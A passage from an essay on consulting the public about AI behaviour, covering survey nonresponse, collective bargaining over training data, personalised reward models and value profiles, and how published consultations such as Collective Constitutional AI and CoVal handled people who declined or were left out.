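Sending more invitations wouldn't solve this. If the staff invited 10,000 leavers and 1,000 replied, they could still report a margin of error of 3 points, even though 90% hadn't replied. Readers need the response rate as well as the margin of error to judge the result.

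Money is better spent on getting replies from a smaller sample, such as by paying people for their time and keeping the survey short. Since these people have already said no once, one invitation and one reminder seem a reasonable limit, with a way to block further contact. An outside survey firm could keep the names from the company, and randomised response could hide individual answers to a sensitive question.

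A survey of leavers also misses people who never had an account. Anthropic (2026) reached some of them in a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the polling company YouGov ran in late 2025. Among people who didn't use AI, 70% worried about it causing job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. Non-users aren't the same as users who opt out, but the 16-point gap is a good reason not to assume that daily users' views on AI represent everyone's. The survey drew on YouGov's online panel, so it probably still missed many people who dislike surveys.

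### Refusing and bargaining as a group

Individual control takes more time than most people have. If the nurse uses 30 services that might train on her data and checks each one for 15 minutes a year, she spends seven and a half hours a year on this. A thousand nurses would spend 7,500 hours on nearly identical work. Settings give people little real control if they have no time to find and understand them.

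A union, an online community or a data intermediary (an organisation that manages data on its members' behalf) could read the terms once and act for everyone. It could also bargain for them. For example, a union with 50,000 members could offer their ratings in return for payment, limits on use or a say in the rules for medical answers. Refusing by default during the talks protects its position, because a refusal is easier to reverse than a permission.

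But a blanket refusal would remove nurses' preferences from the data. Instead, the union could poll its members and send the company the totals, while the chats stay private. If 62% of nurses want the plain figure and 38% don't, the union should report both numbers so that the minority is represented too. The company might worry that the union exaggerated the result, so the two sides may need an independent auditor.

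This depends on who controls the intermediary. If it takes a share of each licence fee, it earns nothing when members refuse, so its managers have a reason to favour deals. Reddit already sells access to its users' discussions, but those users didn't elect it to negotiate for them. Members of a trustworthy intermediary could vote out its leaders, read its contracts and leave.

Members would also need a way to disagree. Suppose 60% of the union's members vote to refuse training and 40% would like to contribute. The union could make refusal the default and let each member override it. That respects the minority but weakens the union's bargaining position, because the company could then offer individual nurses a free subscription to opt in. I expect a union would accept weaker bargaining more readily for personal chats, where each member's own privacy is at stake, than for an archive that members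 built together.

### Personal assistants within shared limits

Some disagreements disappear if each person can have a different answer. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, compare a single combined reward model with personal ones. In the personal version, the reward that person i gives an answer is

rᵢ(answer) = θᵢ · ψ(answer),

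where ψ lists the answer's features and θᵢ holds the weight that person i puts on each. Suppose the features are brevity and caution. The plain figure scores 1 and 0, and the referral scores 0.2 and 1.

| | Weights on brevity and caution | Reward for the plain figure | Reward for the referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 2 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Her colleague | 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| One model with average weights | 1.25 and 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

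The single model refers both of them to a pharmacist, while personal models give each of them the answer they prefer.

Personalisation still depends on other people's data, because the system learns the list of features from everyone's feedback. Park and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that people's weights vary enough to cover every feature. If everyone who cares about answers that work well with a screen reader opts out, the system may never learn that feature, and a blind user who joins later will then be unable to give it more weight.

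Another approach is to ask people about their values directly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used a 57-item questionnaire to score how much each person cares about 19 values, relative to their own average. When someone asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the person's score for that value and tells the assistant to focus on the two values with the highest results.

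For example, the nurse might ask whether to leave a secure hospital job and retrain. Suppose she scores 0.9 on self-direction, 1.2 on caring for others and −0.4 on security, and the relevance of these values to her question is 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.9, 0.6 and −0.4. The assistant would emphasise her independence first, then her wish to care for people, and treat security as a low priority.

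This matched people's profiles better than giving the model their whole profile or their demographic details. Extra training for each value improved the match further. The model was hardest to steer towards values related to personal success and power. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared 152 stored profiles with the values in the model's answers, so the results don't show that those people would have found the advice more useful.

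A value profile is also sensitive, so separate permissions for each use are important. The nurse may be happy for the company to use her profile to answer her questions, but not to train a model for other people.

The company can't use personal settings to decide what the chatbot does for someone who hasn't chosen any, or which settings to offer. It also can't use them to settle questions that affect other people, such as whether the chatbot should help a user deceive a relative. It still needs a shared process for those questions, and for the limits that no user can switch off.

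### Publishing who left and what happened next

For any shared decision, the staff should publish how many people refused and how it responded. If it invited 1,000 people, it might report that 620 answered, 250 never replied, 90 declined, and 40 answered but later withdrew. The last three groups are missing from the result, but only the 130 people who declined or withdrew are known to have refused.

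A breakdown by group would show whether, say, nurses or older people refused more often than others. But it requires personal details about people who wanted to give none. The staff can make questions about these details optional, use only what they already knew when they sent the invitations, and leave out groups so small that readers could identify someone in them.

They should also announce in advance how they will treat people missing from the data, so that nobody can pick the method that gives the result they want after seeing the answers.

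Publishing the reasons for a decision may encourage "losers' consent", political scientists' term for acceptance of a result by the people who lose. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 181 American crowdworkers, who voted on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some had first talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart of other participants' predicted positions and could listen to those participants describe their experiences. Everyone was then told that the decision had gone against them.

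Seeing the chart had large effects, raising trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It didn't measurably change people's support for the policies. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51, but among those interviewed the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so were more upset by losing. Organisers who ask people for a long contribution may therefore need to explain the outcome more fully afterwards.

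The researchers in this experiment fixed every result in advance and chose which participants to show so that the chart matched. People came to trust decisions that no real count had produced, so high trust is poor evidence that a consultation was fair. Nobody in the study had opted out, and people who do might react differently.

### How real consultations compare

AI companies have now run several large consultations, and their published accounts cover some of these points much better than others.

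| Consultation | Who took part | How many declined | Procedure for withdrawing answers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | Not published | Not published | A test model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Not published | Not published | Parts of the Model Spec |
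| Anthropic's survey of Americans | 51,993 people, including non-users | Not published | Not published | No model change reported |

The constitution experiment is the best documented. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. They invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Without this filter, pilot participants had sent in confused and off-topic statements, according to Anthropic's blog post on the project, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*.

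Huang and colleagues thought the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure only partly supports their view, because hearing of ChatGPT takes much less engagement than discussing it in the past month. People who avoided the subject had no chance to say how AI should behave.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The software sorted them into two groups with different opinions, and each statement's score was the share agreeing in one group multiplied by the share agreeing in the other. The cut-off was about 0.723, so a statement with 80% support in one group and 90% in the other would just have missed it, with a score of 0.72. Multiplying the shares protects a minority from being outvoted, but a "pass" lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree", so people with no opinion can help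 to block it.

The organisers identified participants only by random numbers and, to protect their privacy, didn't break down the results by demographic group. As a result, nobody can tell from the analysis whether any group's views were missing. Organisers can still let participants withdraw by giving each one her number as a receipt. Public datasets are a bigger obstacle to withdrawal, because both this project and OpenAI's released participants' answers for other researchers to use, and nobody can recall every copy.

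Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The first showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well on language and maths. It was a research model, but according to *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the experiment also led Anthropic to add one principle about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities to a released model's constitution. About half of the public's ideas already overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, so there was less to add. Anthropic also wrote Claude's current constitution itself, and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

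OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in its study. Requiring people to read English introduced selection bias. OpenAI also didn't show participants the changes to the Model Spec it drew from their answers, so they couldn't say whether it had understood them. Recontacting participants was possible, because 685 of the roughly 1,000 returned for a later study, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The other 31% or so may have refused, lost interest or missed the invitation.

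CoVal also shows how people can take part and still have their views left out of the result. Participants wrote and rated criteria for good answers to each prompt. The full dataset keeps about 15,000 of these, including ones that conflict, while a shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the shorter version omits both the criterion to avoid religious commentary unless the user wanted it and the criterion to include relevant Islamic context.

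Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Yet it matched the crowd's overall ranking of new answers 76% of the time, compared with 75% for the full version. A developer who checked only that score could not tell that anyone's view had been left out.
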